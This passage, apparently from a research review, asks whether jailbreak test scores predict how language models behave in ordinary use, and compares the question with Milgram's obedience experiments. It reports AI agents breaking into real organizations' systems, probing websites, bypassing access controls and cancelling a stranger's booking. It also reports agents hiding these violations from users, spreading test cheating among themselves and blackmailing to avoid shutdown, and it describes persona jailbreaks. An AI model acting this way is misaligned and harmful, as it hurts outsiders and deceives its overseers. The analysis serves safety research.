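where τ is a typical value for the default persona. If v has length one, τ is 5 and the projection h·v is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and restores the projection to 5. A projection above 5 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues chose their settings using persona-swapping attacks, where the repair cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing scores on capability tests. They then replayed the case studies with the same settings, and the models stopped encouraging delusions and isolation. If a repair tuned on attacks also works on conversations that contain no attack, the two kinds of failure probably have something in common. The conversations were few and hand-picked, though, and none of the models was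 at the frontier.

A result from Xun and colleagues is a reason not to generalize this to all attacks. They found that a very small model directly encouraged suicide in about one of every 4,500 responses without being asked to. When they explicitly instructed it to do so, its rate stayed below 10% in every run. A tester who tried the obvious instruction would have found the model fairly resistant and might not have guessed that it sometimes encourages suicide unasked.

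### Claude in the wrong simulation

Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they take actions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised its explanation.

In each test, the model's task was to steal a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

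These inputs were far from ordinary, since they included instructions to attack something. But nobody wanted the models to attack outsiders, so the failure wasn't simply compliance with a harmful request. In effect, the tests presented a false scenario in which an attack was acceptable. Some jailbreaks also use false scenarios, although here nobody meant to deceive the models.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models believing the story. To check this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Anthropic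 now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorization.

How often this happened depends on what one divides by. The four incidents comprised seven runs, and Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts, which gives one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts contained no sign of internet access. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic thought that Claude might have reached the internet. It turned up three incidents comprising six runs, or about one in 23,500. And when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model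 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. (The recreation really was a simulation, and the newer models acted only after stating that it was one, so their 30% may not carry over to real systems.)

Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins on this scale, but less so for the biased reasoning behind them, since Claude Fable 5 had also reasoned its way into price-fixing during a business test after describing the practice as unethical.

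### Agents that were only looking something up

Other agents tried to hack websites when nobody had mentioned hacking. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) studied the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access. One agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally put its own program into a web address.

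On three occasions in May and June 2026, agents that couldn't get data by normal means probed for security flaws in the site that held it. Their targets were a university library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues link two of these attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but the public records are incomplete. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in the same wave of activity did get into staging environments, which are copies of a site that developers use for testing.

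A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), describes two more cases. While looking up school statistics, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including a crude attempt to bypass its filters. Agents looking for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent Library and Archives Canada 899 requests, 13 of which carried attacks. Canada saw no indication of a breach, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

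A schoolteacher or genealogist might ask for either set of facts, but these requests probably came from tests. The American search matches a question in a public benchmark for web research, and Majid and colleagues also suspect that the agents were being tested. The pressure to produce one exact answer may be more typical of testing and training than of everyday use. The scanning records also can't be used to calculate a true failure rate, because they don't show how many agents met the same obstacles and gave up. The problem isn't confined to one company, however. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists models from MiniMax, xAI and the maker of GLM that tried to get past a website's registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, though it didn't establish that any succeeded.

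The clearest case involving an ordinary user is a small one, reported in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it discovered that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

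*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often similar failures happen. The researchers gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file or finding a detail on a web page, and simulated everyday errors like a missing file or a page that wouldn't load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs with such errors, the agent did something their AI grader rated as a medium or severe violation, such as searching through unrelated private files, bypassing access controls, or contacting outsiders. In half of the runs with a violation, the agent didn't tell the user about it. During a trial run, an agent looking for a missing text file on a researcher's site downloaded every text file from the researcher's public code collections. One was a safety test containing requests about bioweapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

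The 64.9% rate covers only tasks that have already gone wrong, and nobody knows what share of real tasks do. The rate also depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 120 times in each of four such programs, on the task with a missing web page. It made false or unsupported claims in 80 runs with one program, but in only one or two runs with each of the others. The number of runs in which it contacted outsiders without authorization ranged from 0 to 65 across the programs. Because the model was the same each time, neither its rate of false or unsupported claims nor its rate of unauthorized contact can be a direct measure of its values.

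### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where much of what an agent reads comes from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code to suit the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

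A much smaller cue was enough to start the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members without it. The sentence accurately described the grading, and any manager might write something like it.

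Vaid's main explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But permission can't fully explain the cheating, because 34% of agents still cheated in an experiment where an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Agents also learn a method that works from the record. An agent that cheats as soon as it learns how may already have had little objection to cheating.

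The habit seems to depend more on the conversation than on the model. Agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbors, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

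Agents in a team normally read each other's work. But the faulty tests were unusual, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates don't carry over to real use. Copying isn't inevitable either, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. But something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, thought to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

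### Would jailbreak tests have predicted these failures?

| Case | Input | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | A film query; hours of probing | Hostility, declarations of love | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Entirely ordinary | Flattery | Widespread; no published rate |
| Long emotional conversations | Ordinary for someone in distress | Support for delusions or isolation | 0.076% of Claude conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs |
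| Claude security tests | Orders to attack, with a false premise | Break-ins at real organizations | Seven known runs |
| Government websites | Ordinary questions, probably from tests | Hacking attempts | A handful known |
| Fitness class | Entirely ordinary | Harm to a stranger | One known case |
| Missing files and pages | Ordinary tasks, simulated errors | Snooping, false reports, bypassed controls | 64.9% of runs with errors |
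| Agent teams | Shared work, faulty test | Cheating | 7% alone, 94% after an accepted cheat |

None of these failures needed an attacker, and several began with requests that anyone might make. People who take jailbreaks seriously can fairly cite them as evidence that users sometimes trigger misbehavior by accident.

But in none of these cases did a model plainly comply with a harmful request. The emotional conversations come closest, because a deluded user wants agreement and gets it. A model could have passed every jailbreak test and still flattered its users, snooped through their files or canceled a stranger's booking. Even Anthropic's pre-release audits, which cover much more than jailbreaks, did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

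Jailbreaks could still be evidence about ordinary failures if both had the same cause. The repair by Lu and colleagues is evidence that persona-swapping attacks and drift do share one. Agents' failures seem to have persistence in common. When the permitted route fails, the agent looks for another and gives too little weight to whom it might harm. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. A model that gives in to a jailbreak may be showing the same excessive helpfulness, but that is a guess, and checking it would require comparing many models on both kinds of failure.

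These cases are also a poor sample. Someone who collects incidents discards the uneventful conversations, much as an attacker discards the prompts that failed. MIRI's memo, for example, lists jailbreaks, chatbot delusions and laboratory tests of blackmail together to show that developers have little control over their models, and it gives no denominator for most of its examples. Carlsmith objects to this kind of counting. Lists of incidents can also make different failures look alike. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people have lumped the 2026 break-ins together even though they involved different failures.

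Selection can also make failures look rarer than they are, because many never reach a list. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, and some of the methods that Majid and colleagues uncovered erased records or made them inaccessible. The man who wanted a fitness class found out what his assistant had done, but in half of the bad runs that Jha and colleagues recorded, the user would have heard nothing about what went wrong.

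## Do models that resist attacks also behave better in ordinary use?

If jailbreaks and ordinary failures share a cause, such as excessive helpfulness, then models that resist attacks should also misbehave less when nobody is attacking them. Researchers can score many models on both properties and see whether the rankings agree, or train one property into a model and measure the other. Comparing rankings is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because a company that takes safety seriously may work on jailbreaks and blackmail by separate methods. Its models will then do well on both even if the two are unrelated.

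### Do the rankings agree?

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through several safety tests. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task the agent completes. A jailbreak test puts 50 forbidden requests into three published attack templates. A misalignment test presents fictional scenarios and counts how often the model blackmails someone or leaks information in 100 decisions.

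The researchers compared the tests using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. To adjust for capability, they also ranked the models on each test and on academic knowledge, worked out how far each test rank departed from what the knowledge rank predicted, and correlated these departures.

After this adjustment, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with the jailbreak test but only 0.13 with the misalignment test. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.72 means that a model that scores higher than another on AgentHarm also scores higher on the jailbreak test about 76% of the time. At 0.13, the figure is 54%, barely above chance. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure harmful compliance, so their agreement is unsurprising. But a model's willingness to carry out harmful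 tasks was a poor predictor of whether it would blackmail someone unasked.

Even so, this is indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because two tests can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. Let a be the correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, and b the correlation between AgentHarm and the misalignment test. The correlation between the jailbreak and misalignment tests must then lie between

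ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.72 and b = 0.13, the third correlation could be anywhere from −0.59 to +0.78. The 0.13 is also imprecise, because with 19 models the usual approximation allows a true value from about −0.4 to +0.6. These results show that the tests are not interchangeable, but a moderate link between jailbreak resistance and unprompted misbehavior could easily exist.

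A model's resistance to one kind of attack is also a poor guide to its resistance to another. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on AgentHarm and on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys planted instructions. The table shows six of them, with scores from 0 to 1 (higher is safer) and each model's rank among the 18.

| Model | Harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Planted instructions (InjecAgent) |
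|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (1st) | 0.32 (17th) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.81 (2nd) | 0.77 (11th) |
| o3-mini | 0.77 (4th) | 0.87 (tied for 6th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 (13th) | 0.94 (1st) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 (16th) | 0.89 (4th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 (tied for last) | 0.81 (9th) |

Across all 18 models, these scores have a rank correlation of about −0.2. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable models, may have come first partly because it attempted harmful tasks and failed.

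The tests agree for some pairs of models. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%, which matches their order on AgentHarm. But two models are too few to show that good behavior on one test generally goes with good behavior on another. Wang and colleagues nearly drew a wrong conclusion from a small sample too. Across seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and a test of whether models recognize harmless behavior, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

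### Capability, effort and time

Capability doesn't seem to move both kinds of score in the same direction. Among the 2024–25 models, the more knowledgeable did worse on the misalignment test (−0.44) and about the same on the jailbreak test (+0.08). In a larger sample of about 40 models, the figures were −0.16 and +0.34, although these changes could be due to chance.

The developer may matter more. Among models with similar knowledge scores, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in misalignment ranks and over half of the variation in jailbreak ranks. That could reflect safety effort, but developers also differ in their training data and the kinds of products they build. Most also contributed only a few models.

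Time is another confounder. OpenAI's scores for traits such as honesty and fairness rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra refuses far more jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons of old and new models will therefore tend to show good conduct and attack resistance rising together, whether or not they have a common source.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues avoided some differences between companies by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests of deception, flattery, harmful compliance, blackmail and other behavior. Scores on any two tests had an average correlation of 0.107. When they shuffled each test's scores among the models, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is probably not due to chance. But it is very weak, and it fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for capability.

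An average over hundreds of pairs can hide groups of tests that agree closely. The researchers therefore looked for a single pattern behind the scores and found one that explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. This pattern partly predicted results on a test left out of the calculation, with a correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after adjusting for capability. The tests they list as tied to the pattern concern deception, factual accuracy, health advice and flattery. None of the listed tests measures resistance to jailbreaks, so the pattern may reflect honesty and care more than robustness.

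*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found a similar grouping in older data. Across nine safety tests, results on the three jailbreak tests were clearly correlated with one another, while many other pairs of tests had very low correlations. The other tests covered behavior such as flattery and unethical conduct in text adventure games.

### Is attack resistance a single property?

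A weak correlation between two measurements can mean that the properties are unrelated, or that one of the measurements isn't measuring a stable property. In one respect, jailbreak tests are very consistent. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models on two standard sets of harmful requests, using measures that account for how much computation an attack requires, and found rank correlations above 0.98 between the two sets. Within one of the models, though, robustness varied about threefold between categories of harm.

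Changing the model's circumstances has a much larger effect than changing the set of requests. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attacks on seven open models with no system prompt, then reused the same attacks after adding one. The system prompts described personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted, and had no obvious connection to safety. The researchers always took the model's most likely response, so random word choice couldn't explain any difference.

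One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of 50 harmful requests without a system prompt and on 58% when a system prompt described a conscientious character. The success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% when the prompt described another personality. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack work better than in the setting the researchers had prepared it for.

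No personality was reliably safe or dangerous. The conscientious prompt raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points, raised another's by 4, and didn't change a third's. Job descriptions that ordinary users had shared online had similar effects on Llama 2 13B. One attack that normally worked 14% of the time worked 64% of the time with the philosophy tutor description and 4% with the performance engineer description.

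These changes can reverse a ranking. Without a system prompt, the attack succeeded 2% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 14% of the time against Llama 2 13B. With the conscientious prompt, the rates were 58% for the 7B model and 14% for the 13B model. A study that correlated attack resistance with ordinary behavior could therefore get a different result if it changed the models' system prompt.

Park and colleagues propose reporting how much a model's attack success rate varies between settings:

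stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates)

For Llama 2 7B, the six rates were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so its stability was 0.60. Without a system prompt, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, 88% and 90%, but their stabilities were 0.88 and 0.62. High stability isn't necessarily good. Vicuna 7B had the highest, 0.98, because the attack nearly always worked.

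Plain harmful requests failed every time, under every personality. So the personality prompts hardly affected how these models responded to undisguised requests, but they greatly affected how well an attack worked. In Llama 2 13B, the average position of the activations along a refusal-related direction had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's success rate across settings. It seems that a personality can move a model closer to the point where refusal fails, and that this doesn't show in the model's behavior until someone attacks it.

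The results come from older, small models with weak defenses. Still, they count against treating one jailbreak score as a measure of a model's values, since a stable disposition against harm shouldn't depend so heavily on whether the model is tutoring philosophy. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even retraining a model in the same way may change its particular weaknesses.

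### Does learning to refuse improve other conduct?

Training experiments avoid the problem of comparing different companies' models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4 during training had also found increased susceptibility to jailbreaks, so the two faults appeared together. But the paper attributes the blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. The refusals and good manners this training taught were adequate for a chatbot but didn't carry over when the model acted as an agent.

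One of their experiments comes close to testing this directly. They trained a model on harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, with either no system prompt or a short, simple one. In another version, they kept the user's messages the same but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were no use for answering the request. Yet when they added this version to the training, the model improved faster on honeypots, which are tests designed to elicit misbehavior such as blackmailing a person or sabotaging research.

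Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore improve behavior that nobody requested. The added benefit was small, though, and depended on varying the circumstances of the requests. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that circumstances matter a great deal. A model trained on jailbreaks only in bare conversations may learn to refuse only in that setting.

The experiments also indicate that changing a model's persona can worsen its behavior even without an attack, much as it does in role-play attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is a very mild persona change. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then partly stops playing the Claude persona and reverts to acting like the fictional AIs it read about before safety training.

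### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of material and measured how often it misbehaved across three honeypots.

| Training material | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, where the model makes the safe choice | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, where the model also explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
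| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right choice made only a modest difference. Examples that included good reasons worked much better, and examples of advice to other people worked as well as the largest set of near copies of the test while using one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was essential, because misbehavior went back up to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

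Training on near copies of the honeypot test didn't reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score in that audit. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on honeypots similar to the test. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such honeypots.

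A model can thus score well because of a narrow repair. Kutasov and colleagues accept such repairs for a specific jailbreak, because they consider it a narrow problem, but not for blackmail, because they treat it as a symptom of a broader failure. This is a judgment rather than a result, but it shows that people who train these models don't assume that every successful jailbreak reveals something general about a model's character.

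Two models can also learn the same behavior and generalize it differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then gave them all the same examples of good behavior in alignment training. Models that had been trained on documents about different values adopted different values. What a model learns from examples of refusal may likewise depend on what it has already learned about its character.

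Both studies are fairly hopeful, since they found ways to make training carry over in experiments. Seven months after "Teaching Claude Why," Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

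### Does training in good conduct make a model harder to attack?

During reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests that were separate from the training material, by 9.1 percentage points on average.

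On the 16 tests built from real ChatGPT use, the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Even training that improves ordinary behavior may look about three times as effective on artificial tests as on tests built from real use.

The gains extended to unrelated subjects. A model trained in good conduct only in conversations about health also cheated less on impossible programming tasks, and its score for honest behavior rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. When the researchers used a broader set of conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The behavior being rewarded seems to have mattered more than the subject of the conversations.

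The researchers tested whether the models would still behave well under pressure by telling them to adopt harmful personas and measuring their average score on five tests about physical and mental health.

| Persona | Ordinary training | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental health adviser | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

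Under the careless adviser persona, the model with ordinary training kept 36% of its original score and the model with trait training kept 74%. Both responded about equally well to the careful adviser persona, so trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore its instructions.

Trait training made the model more cautious. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But on questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so extra refusals can't explain most of the improvement.

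This is the best evidence that good everyday conduct and resistance to attack can have a common source, but the test was fairly gentle. The study used three fixed persona prompts, two of them harmful, while a determined attacker would try thousands of prompts and keep whatever worked. It measured the damage on health questions, which the training had covered. Some training conversations also included adversarial framing, so the model may have been trained directly to resist pressure.

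The researchers also tried to remove good conduct through further training. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier found that teaching a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in ways unrelated to code. Jagadeesh and colleagues produced a similar effect by training on bad medical advice. In a model that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, scores fell by 0.36 for general good conduct and by 0.46 on questions about alignment. In the model with trait training, they fell by only 0.08 and 0.07. On one of two health tests, this model's answers got worse by almost as much as the other model's, so it had learned the bad advice, but this had little effect on the rest of its behavior.

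However, only one of the two models had gone through any reinforcement learning, so they differed in more than the trait training. The researchers acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make existing behavior harder to change. If so, it could also entrench bad behavior.

Attack resistance and ordinary conduct seem to improve or worsen together when training changes something general in the model, such as its honesty or its picture of its own character. When training repairs a particular weakness, attack resistance improves without a matching improvement in ordinary conduct, and no one can tell from a jailbreak score which kind of training produced it. A language model could resist every known attack and still behave badly in other ways, much as the robust image classifiers withstood small pixel changes but didn't process images as people do. For the models tested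 so far, a good or bad jailbreak score is weak evidence that everyday conduct is likewise good or bad.

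## Can people be made to act against their values, and what does that show?

If enough pressure can make decent people behave badly, then a successful attack on a model is weaker evidence that the model lacks good values. In the 2023 post with the line about ChatGPT not jailbreaking itself, Pope claims that for any person, however moral, some sensory inputs, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion, would cause bad behavior. Pope argues that since we don't conclude from this that everyone is unaligned, good values can't require perfect robustness in an AI system either.

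In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI argued that an aligned system wouldn't necessarily be dangerous just because attackers could exploit it, especially if it could improve itself and fix the weakness. FAR.AI was more worried about a future in which even superintelligent systems stay exploitable, since they might constantly attack one another or need some kind of truce.

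Pope's examples involve far more pressure than most jailbreaks do. Starvation would wear down almost anyone, but a person who helped plan a murder because the request came as a poem would seem to have only a weak objection to murder. Nearly everyone accepts that people have a breaking point, so the useful evidence is how much pressure it takes to reach it.

### An earlier warning about human values

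Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, had already used the same premise to argue for more caution. In two posts from December 2018, listed on the forum LessWrong under *Human-AI Safety*, Dai pointed out that machine-learning systems go wrong on inputs unlike their training examples and saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. Dai argued that even a well-meaning AI might give people powers, temptations or arguments that their values don't prepare them for. By trying to find out what people most want, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. The *Human safety problem* page on Issa Rice's wiki quotes a description of a person as a badly designed AI, "full of security holes," that has passed tests on only a narrow range of inputs.

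One commenter answered that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason slowly and notice that a situation is strange. Dai replied that careful reasoning can fail too, and gave cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as possible cases of people exploiting such weaknesses in others. Another researcher agreed that people behave badly on some inputs but doubted that the comparison helped much, because the available remedies are so different.

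A third commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong, since they are the standard by which we would judge the error. Dai answered that our values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations, and that our choices outside it may be close to random. On this view, nobody should treat a person's choices in a bizarre situation as that person's real values. But human values would then also be shallow in the sense used for models, as dispositions that hold only on familiar inputs. People and models would differ in the size of the familiar region, which Pope's argument doesn't measure.

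### Milgram's experiments

The best-known attempt to get ordinary people to do serious harm took place at Yale between August 1961 and May 1962. The psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what they thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a man in the next room, called the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and there were no shocks. The volunteer heard him protest, then scream, then fall silent. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter gave a series of prompts, from a request to continue up to "you have no other choice."

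In the baseline version, 25 of 40 people went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who had read the plan expected about one in 800 to do so. But the baseline is only one of 23 versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying, and some of its figures are below.

| What was different from the baseline | Gave the maximum shock |
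|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the volunteer read the questions | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Nothing (baseline) | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The volunteer held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter left and could be reached by phone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
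| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow volunteers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The volunteer chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Across all 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, 43.6% of the 740 participants gave the maximum shock, and a majority did so in only eight versions. When people could choose the voltage, 39 of 40 stopped short of the maximum. That is good evidence that most of them had a real aversion to hurting a stranger, yet in the baseline version an hour in a laboratory overcame that aversion in most people.

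Milgram's baseline condition is also closer to an attack than to a random sample of stressful situations. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) reviews archival work suggesting that Milgram repeatedly adjusted the procedure to get high compliance, and that the film teachers use in class plays down how many people resisted. Anyone who reports only the 63% compliance rate is presenting the result of a search for a damaging input as typical, which is what the optimists accuse jailbreakers of doing.

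The basic effect has held up in later work, though. In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues repeated the procedure in Poland but stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. According to Pacific Standard's *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders*, 90% of their participants reached that point, compared with 85% of Milgram's. Because of the limit, nobody knows how many of the Polish participants would have continued to 450 volts.

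### Did the volunteers know they were doing harm?

Obedience would reveal little about the volunteers' values if they had guessed that the shocks were fake. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, examined an analysis by Milgram's assistant that Milgram never published. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments*, reports that in 656 questionnaires, believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

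But the participants reported their beliefs afterwards, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious reason to claim they had doubted the shocks were real. Other researchers reanalyzed Milgram's data and argued in Scientific American that participants had overwhelmingly believed the setup was real. They also asked why people would become so distressed about shocks they knew to be fake.

Experiments with real shocks rule out disbelief as the explanation for obedience, because the person receiving the shock really feels it. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) reported having tested about 800 volunteers, of whom only 27 disobeyed orders, 21 of them for the other person's sake. However, the shocks in this line of research are mild, so obeying is a much smaller wrong than it would have been in Milgram's laboratory if his shocks had been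 real.

People do not always obey at such a high rate, either. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), researchers counted refusals order by order, so a participant could refuse one shock and give the next. All the military cadets they tested refused at least once. Between 62% and 66% of the cadets refused for the other person's sake in at least a tenth of the trials, as did 71% to 75% of civilians. Five civilians gave many shocks that nobody had ordered. A study that measured only obedience would have missed this behavior, much as a jailbreak test misses a model that does harm without being asked.

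The dispute over whether Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real closely resembles the one over whether a model knows that a request is harmful. The evidence suggests that some volunteers doubted the shocks, but too many were distressed for doubt to explain most of the obedience.

### Against their values, or for another value?

Milgram thought that obedient people enter an "agentic state," in which they hand responsibility to an authority and stop attending to the victim. Recordings of the sessions are evidence against this. Dolan (2016), in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light*, describes a study of 117 participants in which both those who obeyed and those who eventually quit had tried to resist the experimenter. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, ran a simulated version with 40 people.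 FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, cites that study as evidence that many participants tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers. Participants seem to have stayed concerned for the victim while they went on giving shocks. Something similar may happen in persona attacks on models, where the harm signal stays high and the model complies anyway.

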